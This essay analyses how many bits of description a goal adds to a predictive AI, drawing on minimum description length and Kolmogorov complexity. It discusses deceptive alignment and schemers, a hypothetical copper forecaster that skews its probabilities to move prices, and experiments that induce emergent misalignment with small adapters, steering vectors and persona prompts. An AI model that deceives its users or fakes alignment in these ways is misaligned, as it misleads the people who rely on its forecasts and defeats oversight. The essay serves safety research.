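# The Description Length of a Goal Added to a Capable World Model

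## What does it mean to say that a goal costs a number of bits?

The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program in some fixed language that specifies it. Statisticians use this measure to choose between explanations of data, and AI safety researchers use it to ask what kind of system a training process is likely to produce.

A system trained only to predict may come to hold a detailed world model, the part of it that represents how the world works and that its predictions draw on. A plain predictor outputs its best probability estimate regardless of what the estimate leads to. A goal-directed predictor has the same world model and predicts nearly as well, but it sometimes changes an answer to bring about some outcome. The marginal description length of the goal is the number of extra bits needed to describe the goal-directed predictor to someone who already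 has the description of the plain one.

People disagree about how many bits a goal takes. Some think a few are enough, because the world model already represents the outcome and the goal only has to point to it. Others think a goal is useless without the means to plan, choose when to act and keep other answers compatible, which take far more bits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes training pure predictors, leans towards the larger number but makes its case in terms of rarity. It argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that few predictors do so. Rarity is closely related to description length, and the relation begins with how machine learning scores a forecast.

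### Log loss and two-part codes

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.1 to the workers at a copper mine going on strike this month. Its log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is 0.15 bits if they don't strike and 3.32 bits if they do. Losses add across forecasts, so a system that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three events that all occurred has a total loss of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

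The bits measure the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver what happened, and both have a copy of the forecaster. They can agree on short codewords for the outcomes that the forecaster rates as likely and longer ones for the rest. To run codewords together without commas, they need a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives 0, 10 and 11 as an example for three messages. The set 0, 10, 01 fails because a receiver could read 010 as 0 followed by 10 or as 01 followed by 0.

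The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords of a prefix code can be by requiring that the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords be at most 1. For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. Probabilities also sum to 1, so every probability distribution yields a prefix code in which an outcome of probability p has a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. Log loss in bits is the length of the message, before rounding, in the code built from the forecaster's probabilities.

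Suppose we give the copper forecaster the goal of raising the copper price. Talk of a strike pushes the price up, so the system might output a strike probability of 0.4 when its best estimate is 0.1. We call an answer like this a deviation. If 0.1 is the right estimate, then nine times in ten there is no strike and the deviation adds 0.58 bits to the code length, and one time in ten there is a strike and the deviation shortens the code by 2 bits. On average, it adds about a third of a bit. No deviation can make this average negative, because when outcomes follow a distribution P, the code built from P has the shortest expected length.

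The receiver may not have a copy of the forecaster, so a two-part code also counts the bits needed to describe it. Grünwald states the rule as choosing the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits that describe the hypothesis plus the bits that describe the data with its help. Take a sequence of 10,000 binary digits, 2,000 of them ones. Encoding it as tosses of a fair coin takes 10,000 bits. A sender can instead use 14 bits to state the number of ones and then encode the digits as tosses of a coin with that bias, which takes about 7,219 bits, for a total of about 7,233.

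A goal looks like a poor addition by this standard because it lengthens the hypothesis, and any deviations it produces on the training data lengthen the description of the data given that hypothesis. But a goal may replace something longer, or it may produce no deviations on the training data, in which case only the length of its own description counts against it.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write out the same sum for neural networks. The bits for the hypothesis are −log₂ of the probability that a prior assigns to the network's weights, and the bits for the data are the standard log loss. The log loss is uncontroversial, but the bits for the hypothesis depend on which prior the analyst picks, and that choice can be arbitrary.

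*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids picking one. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The sender transmits the data in blocks, encoding each block with the network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver repeats the same training. The receiver therefore ends up with the trained network without being sent any weights. The message is longer than if the sender had encoded all the data with the final network, and the excess serves as L(H). For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

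In such a message, the bits that describe the model do not occupy a separate block. Similarly, a goal's description length is a difference between two total lengths, so the network may not contain a component of that size.

### The length of the shortest program

The most general way to describe a hypothesis is to write a program for it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give two simple examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, while a string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself. For a function, K is the length of the shortest program that computes its values to any requested precision. A predictor is a function from questions to probabilities, so it also has a Kolmogorov complexity.

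The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. K(goal) on its own would be very large, since a program with no input would have to spell out what copper, a price and a market are. The dispute is about K(goal | world model), which leaves out those descriptions because the world model already supplies them.

A chain rule connects the two kinds of complexity:

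K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*), up to an additive constant,

where x* is the shortest program for x. The length of a whole is the length of one part plus the length of the other part given the first. The asterisk is easy to overlook, but Grünwald and Vitányi warn that with plain x in its place the equation holds only up to terms that grow like a logarithm, and that nobody can remove those terms. For a world model whose shortest description runs to a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30. An error of that size would swallow the whole price of a goal on the cheap view.

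Let P be the plain predictor and G the goal-directed one. Applying the chain rule to the pair in both orders gives

K(G) − K(P) = K(G | P*) − K(P | G*), again up to a constant.

K(G | P*) is the marginal description length, the number of bits needed to specify the goal-directed system given the plain predictor. The difference in total length between the two systems is approximately this number minus the number of bits needed to recover the plain predictor from the goal-directed system. If the goal is added to an intact plain predictor, a short instruction to switch the goal off recovers the predictor, so the difference in total length is close to the marginal description length. If the goal replaces the instruction to predict, recovering the predictor means supplying that instruction again, and the goal-directed system may be hardly longer than the plain one, or even shorter. Two people can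 therefore agree on the marginal description length and still disagree about the total.

No program computes K. One can bound K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for x, but there is no general way to tell whether the latest is the shortest. Someone who thinks goals take few bits can write a short program for a goal-directed predictor, and its length is a permanent upper bound. Someone who thinks goals take many bits needs a lower bound, and a consistent formal system can prove high complexity for only finitely many strings. The remaining option is a counting argument. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so less than a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length have a program more than k bits shorter than themselves. This kind of argument can show that most objects of some kind take many bits to describe, but not that any particular one does.

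### From bits to odds

Counting also turns lengths into probabilities. If coin tosses determine each bit of a computer's program, the chance that they spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so a program k bits longer is 2^(−k) times as likely. Three extra bits make a program one-eighth as likely, ten bits about a thousandth, and twenty bits about a millionth.

An object usually has many programs, and its probability under this scheme is the sum of theirs. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) restates a theorem of L. A. Levin that K(x), the length of the shortest program, equals the logarithm of one over that sum, up to a constant. The shortest program's length therefore determines the object's probability up to a constant factor. If a goal-directed predictor's shortest description is k bits longer than the plain predictor's, its prior odds relative to the plain predictor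 are about 2^(−k).

Each bit of log loss on the training data halves a hypothesis's probability, just as each bit of description length does. If the copper goal takes 20 bits to describe, its odds start at about one in a million. If the training data contain about sixty questions on which the goal leads to a deviation like the one above, the expected loss adds another 20 bits and the odds fall to about one in a trillion. If there are no such questions, the odds stay at one in a million.

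All of this assumes a learner that draws hypotheses with probability 2^(−length). Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, is not designed to be such a learner, and how closely it resembles one is contested. For instance, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) derives its measure of simplicity from the geometry of the loss around a solution.

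### Whose language?

The number of bits depends on the language used to describe the goal. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant C such that the complexities of every object x in the two languages differ by at most C. To prove this, suppose we write a translator from Java to LISP, in LISP. The translator followed by the shortest Java program for x is a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the translator's length. A translator from LISP to Java, written in Java, similarly bounds how much the Java complexity can exceed the LISP complexity.

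The constant that depends on the choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, but it can be much larger than the cost of a goal. A translator for a real programming language takes at least thousands of bits, and the dispute is over whether a goal costs five bits, fifty, or five hundred. Grünwald and Vitányi write, "A statement such as K(a) = b is not very meaningful." Grünwald points out that after seeing a sequence, it is always possible to design a code that sends it as the single digit 1. Similarly, one could design a programming language with a one-bit instruction for "the predictor that pushes up the price of copper". A claim that a goal costs a few bits is therefore neither right nor wrong unless it specifies the language.

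The claim that a goal costs some number of bits becomes more meaningful when the goal is described in the world model's own language. A system that forecasts commodity markets well must have internal representations of copper, prices, strikes and traders, and some procedure for working out what follows from what. We can treat these as the words of a language, each with a length that depends on how much the model uses it. Saying that a goal costs 20 bits then means that some 20-bit string in that language, added to the plain predictor, is enough to produce the goal-directed one. Anything the language has no word for must be built from existing words, and the lengths of all those words count toward the total.

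Shaw and colleagues describe a network that fits this picture exactly. They show how to set the weights of a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so that most of the network works as an interpreter for a program held in learned embeddings placed in front of the input. With a suitable prior, the description length of the network is the length of that program. Describing a change of behaviour then takes as many bits as describing the change to the program, and the interpreter adds none. But Shaw and colleagues obtained the weights from a compiler. When they tried ordinary optimisers on an algorithmic task for which they had built a compact solution by hand, the optimisers failed to find solutions of that kind from a random start. It is an assumption that trained networks divide into a vocabulary and a short program written in it, and a bit count for a goal is only as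 reliable as that assumption.

A program's length is different from its running time. A program that tries every possible answer, uses the world model to simulate what each would lead to, and outputs the one with the highest copper price is only a few instructions long, but it might run for centuries. A table that lists the best answer to every question is quick to consult but extremely long. K measures only length. Shaw and colleagues use a version that counts only programs that halt within a set number of steps and a set amount of memory. As those limits tighten, the shortest program that qualifies stays the same length or gets longer. A neural network has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of sequential steps for each output. A planner that needs very few bits with no time limit may therefore need many more, in the form of shortcuts and rules of thumb, to finish within those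 steps.

### The ledger

The marginal description length of a goal breaks down into four items, and the copper example has a use for all of them. The pointer is the short internal name that picks out the outcome, here "copper price, up". The planner is the procedure that turns the goal and the world model into a choice of output: it has to work out that 0.4 serves the goal better than 0.1. The recogniser determines on which inputs a deviation is worth making, since most questions have no bearing on copper and many of those that do come from people who will never trade on the answer. Consistency maintenance keeps other answers compatible with the deviation. A system that puts the chance of a strike at 0.4 and then, asked about next month's output from the same mine, forecasts a normal month has given itself away. Planner, recogniser and consistency maintenance together make up the overhead.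 The sum is

marginal description length ≤ pointer + planner + recogniser + consistency maintenance − whatever these share,

with every item priced given the world model, and up to a constant for the instruction that joins them.

The sign is "at most" because four programs and an instruction for joining them form one program for the whole, but a shorter one may exist. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the underlying property, that K(x, y) is at most K(x) + K(y) up to a constant, as one that still holds when everything is conditional on another object, which here is the world model.

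The subtraction at the end can be large. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the mutual information of two objects as K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the bits of description that they can share. Suppose, in an invented example, that a planner takes 40 bits to describe by itself and a recogniser takes 30. If the recogniser is little more than the planner run on the question "would a different answer here move the price?", it might take only 5 more bits once the planner is in place. The two then share 25 bits, and describing both takes 45 bits instead of 70. Much of the disagreement about goals is over how much description can be shared in this way, including with the world model. Bits shared with the world model are left out of the sum from the start.

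The pointers to all possible goals form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−pointer length) over all goals is at most 1. If the overhead is about the same for each goal, the prior odds that a system has any goal, rather than being a plain predictor, are therefore at most 2^(−overhead), however long the individual pointers are. Pointer length affects which goal a system is likely to have, while overhead affects whether it is likely to have one. If the copper goal has a 20-bit pointer and the overhead is 10 bits, the odds of that goal are about one in a billion, but the odds of there being any goal could be as high as one in a thousand.

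## Why would a goal be cheap once a world model exists?

The pointer argument starts from the concepts that a plain predictor already has. A commodity forecaster has concepts of copper, strikes and traders. A predictor that learns from a broad range of text has to represent much more, including money, governments, individual people and probably the company that develops it, since people write about that company. Any of these could be the object of a goal. Giving the predictor a goal would only require naming the object and specifying what should happen to it. The name is short because it refers to something the predictor already represents, just as a variable's name in a program is shorter than the code that computes its value.

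The argument holds only if the world model contains the right concept, the concept has a short name, and inserting that name into some part of the system changes what the system does. The length of the name is the easiest of these to measure.

### What a name costs

A program refers to some of its concepts constantly and to others hardly ever. Giving short names to the frequent ones makes the whole program shorter, just as short codewords for likely outcomes shorten a message. The best code gives a concept x a name of about

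−log₂ (references to x ÷ references to everything)

bits. A concept that accounts for one reference in a thousand costs about 10 bits, and a concept used half as often costs one bit more. The formula counts references inside the model's own program, which are different from mentions in the training text and from the number of times the program runs a function. If a concept is one of a trillion things that the model refers to equally often, its name takes log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits. By comparison, picking one word out of a dictionary of half a million takes 19.

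Context makes names shorter. A number usually follows a plus sign, so a good code needs very few bits to indicate that a number comes next. In such a code, the length of a name in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability given what precedes it. Suppose that one reference in 4,096 is to the concept of a price, that one in 128 of those concerns copper, and that "up" and "down" are equally common. The pointer "copper price, up" then takes 12 + 7 + 1 = 20 bits.

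Describing a goal that combines several concepts takes as many bits as all their names together, unless the combination has a name of its own. Four 15-bit names, for example, take 60 bits. If people often discuss the combination, the model has to predict text about it and probably has a concept for it. Even if it is only one of the trillion most notable things in the world, its name takes about 40 bits, plus a short instruction to carry it out. "Corner the copper market" would take a long expression to build from buyers, warehouses and contracts, but traders already have a phrase for it. People can therefore shorten a goal's description by writing about it where developers collect training data, though it's unclear by how much. More examples would probably lead the model to represent the concept in more detail, and so to refer to it more often, but twice as many examples need not mean twice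 as many references.

These figures describe an idealised learner. They assume that a trained network approximates a program that reuses its own functions, and that the network contains an interpreter for that program. They also assume that later phases of training can use the world model from the first phase without adding to the description length, and that training selects programs by length alone, within a generous limit on running time. Current networks don't fit this description. They seem to rely more on specialised circuits and interpolation between examples, and a network that doesn't call its own functions by name may have nothing that corresponds to the length of a name.

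### A goal written out, pointed at, or replaced

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, Evan Hubinger (2022) compares three systems that all behave perfectly in training. He assumes that training has become so demanding that a system can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. He divides each system's description into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. All three need roughly the same world model and procedure, so the difference in length comes from the objective.

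An internally aligned system has the developers' objective written out in full. A corrigibly aligned system has a pointer to something in the world that determines what the developers want, and pursues whatever they want. A deceptively aligned system, which other writers call a schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and reasons that behaving well now will get it more coins later. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, the written-out objective and the pointer both get longer, while "gold coins" stays the same length. The schemer's reasoning takes computation each time the system runs, but Hubinger holds that it adds nothing to the description. He concludes that a preference for short descriptions favours the schemer once the training objective is complex enough.

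The argument that a goal adds little description length depends on pointers being short, but Hubinger explains that a pointer gets longer because it has to pick out the right thing. A duckling follows a very short rule when it treats the first thing it sees as its mother, but that rule fails if a person hatched the egg. A rule that always finds the mother needs more facts about mothers. Similarly, "what the developers want" could pick out a number that the training code computes, the transistors that store the number, or the instructions of whoever sits in a certain chair, and demanding training would penalise the wrong choice.

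This difficulty matters a great deal to developers trying to give a system one particular goal, but less to people worried that a predictor will end up with some goal or other, because a system that tries to raise the copper price in London rather than in Shanghai is still goal-directed.

The comparison also looks different for a system trained only to predict, because its training objective is short. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, that Hubinger and his co-authors elsewhere rate "minimize next-token prediction error" as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If they are right, replacing the instruction to predict with another goal saves hardly any bits. Adding a goal to an intact plain predictor saves none and adds at least the length of the pointer.

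Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, objects that the schemer has no real advantage even when the training objective is complex. A schemer has to know the objective to comply with it, so its world model must contain a representation of it. The aligned system has the same world model, so its objective can be a pointer to that representation, and the pointer is about as short as a goal like "gold coins".

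One answer to Kirk also weakens the pointer argument. A learner with a strong bias toward short descriptions might shorten the world model too, perhaps to little more than a model of physics, and compute everything else while running. Its description would then contain no stored representation of the developers' wishes, or of the copper price, for a goal to point at. Only goals that can be stated briefly in the language of physics would add little to the description length.

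### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of the schemer's advantage. He supposes that a network has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the network has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would therefore use at most 999,999 fewer parameters than a model whose goal was honesty, which is about a millionth of the network.

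Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to use a concept as a goal once the model has the concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't clear why pursuing it should take more than pursuing pleasure, since in both cases the goal amounts to "go for that".

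Complex concepts needn't have longer names, though one could argue that they do from an example of Carlsmith's. He imagines a database in which pleasure is the 15th entry and *wabi-sabi* the 125,355th, so the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. But the frequency formula gives long names to rare concepts, and complex concepts needn't be rare. Honesty is complicated, for example, and people refer to it all the time.

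To estimate an upper limit on how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. A 50-bit string for each would be enough to tell them apart, so a reasonably efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a code of average length, a schemer's goal takes at most 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be quite small. He also doubts that the picture of pointers and databases deserves much weight.

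Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training selects between algorithms. Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect simplicity is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, and 50 parameters in a trillion would make almost no difference to performance. But a learner that draws programs with probability 2^(−length) would favour a program 50 bits shorter by about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming roughly this kind of learner, though he doesn't take that assumption for granted himself. Hubinger doesn't estimate the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive systems. He says the non-deceptive system could be 10 bits behind or 10,000, and when a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, he replied that a gap of only one or two bits in either direction would surprise him.

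These odds compare two particular systems. The probability distribution over all possible goals also depends on how one describes the space of goals, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) points out.

If training selected strongly for short goals regardless of what the system had learned along the way, it should produce schemers with the shortest long-term goal available. Carlsmith's example is a system that wants to maximise hydrogen although its training was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction, and common stories about schemers give them goals that resemble something in their training. The frequency formula could repair the argument, since a concept that was prominent in training may have a shorter name. But the training objective was prominent too, so its name also gets shorter. In a forecaster, the most used concepts would include probability, evidence and the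 question at hand, which are the concepts needed to state the instruction to predict.

### Goals the world model has no word for

The pointer argument assumes that the object of the goal is already among the world model's concepts. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a large class of goals for which this may be false. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, and the pictures don't draw attention to it. The person ranks that world about level with a similar one that has no genocide, although they would much prefer the second. They care about the state of the world, and the pictures are only evidence of it.

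A person's preferences are about latent variables, which are quantities in their own model of the world that they infer and don't observe directly. The AI has a different model, which may contain no variable that matches theirs. This is known as ontology mismatch. For example, physicians once wanted to restore the balance of the four humours. A modern model of the body contains blood and bile but nothing that corresponds to that balance, so there is nothing for a pointer to refer to.

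A system that predicts what people say can get around this. To predict what a humoral physician would write, it needs some representation of his concept of balance, and a pointer could pick out "whatever this physician would call balanced". That might take a few more names. But a system could satisfy this pointer by misleading the physician, because it picks out his judgement. People generally want the thing itself, not a favourable estimate of it. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough once a system optimises for it. Optimising for even a perfect model of human judgement would favour options that look good to people over options that are good.

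Ontology mismatch adds much more to the description length of human values than to that of the copper goal, because an exchange publishes the copper price every day. The mismatch leaves fewer goals with short descriptions, but a predictor needs only one concept with a ready name to have a goal.

Exceptions can also make a goal long to describe, even when its main object has a short name. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's values as a function that assigns a value to every outcome the person cares about. That function could be a single rule or an enormous table. Suppose the copper goal comes with conditions, such as no mine accidents, no help for one particular trader and no action during a war. If each condition takes three 15-bit names, ten conditions add 450 bits to a 20-bit pointer. If all ten follow from one concept already in the model,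 such as what the public would consider a scandal, one name can replace the list. The description length depends on the shortest rule that generates the exceptions, so a long list of exceptions is not by itself evidence of a long rule.

Even the plain copper goal is incomplete, because "copper price, up" doesn't specify when. Hubinger thinks that turning a short-range aim into a long-term one is a short and simple change. Kirk disagrees, arguing that the system must already be able to represent the long term and plan for it. He adds that some aims are hard to change this way because they only make sense at a certain moment, such as starting to wrap up a task before time runs out. If the copper forecaster predicts prices years ahead, adding a time horizon to its goal probably takes just one more name, but if it only predicts tomorrow's price, it may have no concept of the long term to point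 to.

### Where would the name go?

A name has no effect unless some part of the system treats what it names as a goal. Hubinger assumes such a part, which the literature calls a goal slot, in dividing the system into world model, procedure and objective. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that training is unlikely to produce one.

One of their reasons is that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue whatever goal is placed in its slot has to keep information that is useless for its actual goal and give up shortcuts that would work only for that goal. This is a good argument about systems with narrow tasks, but a general predictor has to keep information about anything someone might ask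 about, so prediction already requires a broad world model. Prediction doesn't obviously require a planner, which is a general procedure that takes any concept and works out how to bring it about.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective may have little to do with what a system does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system adopts the plan with the lowest estimate. As the number of plans grows, the system will adopt one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to adopt a scheme such as blackmailing the hospital's administrators, because such plans aren't the best match for the simple features that the classifier learned.

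A copper forecaster could fail in the same way. If it searched for the answer with the highest internal estimate of the future copper price, it might find a strange answer that inflates the estimate without affecting the market. A short pointer to the estimate would then specify a goal that the system pursues badly. How badly depends on how many different answers it can consider. A forecaster that can only output a probability between 0 and 1 has far fewer strange options than a system that writes free text.

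Belrose and Pope's broader view, which they call goal reductionism, is that a goal is a summary of patterns in behaviour. A trained system has many habits that different contexts trigger, and observers may find it convenient to describe them as the pursuit of something. If that is right, there is no pointer whose length we could measure. The goal's description length would be the total length of the habits minus whatever they share. This length might not be small.

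They raise another problem for any attempt to get probabilities from name lengths. If a language gives short encodings to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". The frequency formula has this weakness. Saying that the copper goal takes 20 bits restates a guess about how often the model refers to copper prices, so the 20 bits can't count as evidence for that guess.

A commenter on the essay replies that arguments about powerful AI already assume the system can plan and deceive. On this view, training has overcome whatever made those abilities unlikely, so only the goal is left to specify. The commenter adds that leaving the goal blank takes fewer bits than specifying it, because a slot that keeps its random initial bits gives the system a goal without using any bits to choose one. This answers the objection that scheming is too complicated to arise, but it assumes that the system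 has a slot for its goal.

In reply to critics, Belrose calls the section on goal slots "an argument in the alternative". The essay mainly argues against treating all possible goals as equally likely, and this section is for readers who still want to do so. The section matters more to the pointer argument than the main argument does, because we can calculate a pointer's length without assuming that all goals are equally likely, but the pointer is useless if the system has no slot for it.

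Carlsmith suggests a version of the argument that doesn't need a slot, in which gradient descent might reuse the parameters that already represent a concept so that the concept starts to guide behaviour directly. Suppose the copper forecaster already computes how its answers will affect the market, because traders react to them and it can't predict prices well otherwise. Strengthening the connection between its prediction that an answer would raise the price and its choice of answer would make it favour such answers. If the forecaster doesn't compute the effects of its own answers, the change has to add that computation too. In either case, the description length of the added goal depends on how much of the network has to change, rather than on the length of a name. Researchers can measure how much has to change by altering trained models.

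## How small a change has been enough to give a language model a new aim?

Adding a sentence to a model's input or adjusting some of its weights gives us a description of a new system, which consists of the old model plus the change. The size of the change is therefore an upper bound on the marginal description length of whatever behaviour it produces. A large change tells us little about the true cost, while a small change shows that the behaviour takes few bits. Most experiments of this kind produce behaviour that is on for every input, so they leave out the cost of a recogniser. (Researchers have also made models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts appear, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts.)

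*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea measurable. It defines the complexity of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when given the model's weights as input. Each program in the paper contains a compressed prompt, a small set of new weights, or compressed training data on which it retrains the model. The length includes every bit of the program except the standard software libraries it calls.

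### The length of a prompt

If a receiver has the model, a prompt can be sent in a code built on the model's own probabilities. The prompt's length in bits is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, which are words and word fragments. The sentence "Give the forecasts that will push the price of copper up over the next year" is about 15 tokens long, so it takes 45 to 75 bits if we assume 3 to 5 bits per token. The true losses would be uneven. "Copper" might take ten bits and "year" after "over the next" less than one, so cutting the predictable words would save little. The total is two to four times the 20 bits for "copper price, up", partly because the sentence also includes a time horizon and an instruction to choose forecasts by their effect.

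The sentence works only if the model treats it as an instruction. Chat models do, because their developers trained them to. A model trained only to predict text would treat it as the opening of a document and might continue with more requests. For such a model, the prompt can describe an author instead, for example with "The forecasts below come from a trader who owns copper and wants its price to rise". This description is about as long as the instruction, and the model then predicts what such a trader would write. The goal belongs to the character, and the model's output serves it only as well as the trader's own writing would.

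Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits raised one of them, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs in their study were mostly compressed prompts containing worked examples.

Getting the best score from such a model took far more bits. The smaller OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million to reach its peak on the maths problems. After post-training, the later phases that turn a text predictor into an assistant, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits. Post-training included data for the same maths task, which may explain part of the drop in the length needed. Still, a short prompt in a chat model draws on information that post-training added and that a plain predictor would lack.

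One can also ask how unlikely a character is before anyone prompts for it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples answered in the character of, say, a psychopath. They modelled its answers with Bayes' rule:

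log odds of the character = log prior odds + log evidence from the examples.

In base 2, each term is measured in bits. A character with prior odds of one to a thousand needs about 10 bits of evidence to reach even odds. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then switched quickly once the evidence offset the prior. Each example added less evidence than the one before. The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out cases.

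The example answers are at most 128 yes-or-no choices, or 128 bits, though the statements they respond to add more. Bigelow and colleagues chose characters they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples, so other characters may take more.

### Adapters and emergent misalignment

An adapter changes a model's weights using relatively few adjustable numbers. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the model uses W + AB in place of W. The rank r is the number of columns in A, and the adapter has r × (inputs + outputs) adjustable numbers. If a model's internal activations are lists of 5,120 numbers, a rank-1 adapter on one square matrix has 10,240 numbers, or about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each.

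Developers usually put adapters throughout the network. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that adapters across Qwen2.5-7B have about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, or about 40 million and 1.3 billion bits.

Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, about 20% of its answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, and some praised dictators. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They also found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it.

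Follow-up work has mostly confirmed the effect, but at very different rates. Usually a second language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with rank-1 adapters and got 10.4% misaligned answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial data.

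A bound of 164,000 bits is thousands of times larger than the pointer in the copper example, but adapters are a very inefficient way to encode a change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) computed most of their adapter from the model's existing weights and fixed random matrices. A program can regenerate both, so only the remaining coefficients count as new information. Training 13 coefficients of 16 bits each, or 208 bits plus the code and the random seed, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The gain may be smaller, because a comparison table in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work of 88.2% for the model before this training. Across six maths benchmarks in that table, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion parameters.

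Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a skill that the model largely had already. When they trained 13 coefficients on written solutions instead, the score reached only 83%. The emergent misalignment experiments above also trained on written examples, so a persona might need more than 13 numbers. The result still shows that an adapter can be many thousands of times longer than the shortest description.

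The training data can also serve as the description, since a receiver with the same model can decode them and repeat the training. If the 6,000 insecure answers averaged 100 tokens at one bit each, they would take 600,000 bits. That is far fewer than rank-1 adapters throughout the network would take, but more than one rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. The data also determine which disposition the model acquires. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

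### Steering along a direction

In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on different bad datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If one direction is enough, the change can be a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations whenever the model runs. For one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, the vector has 5,120 numbers, or 82,000 bits.

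The vector may have a much shorter description. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without further training. He had the model read the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and recorded the difference in its activations. Adding the directions he extracted this way produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

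Nadaf used twelve pairs of descriptions for each subject area. At an assumed 60 bits each, the 24 descriptions take 1,440 bits. The model writes the responses itself, so someone who has the model could rebuild the vector from a few thousand bits of text and code.

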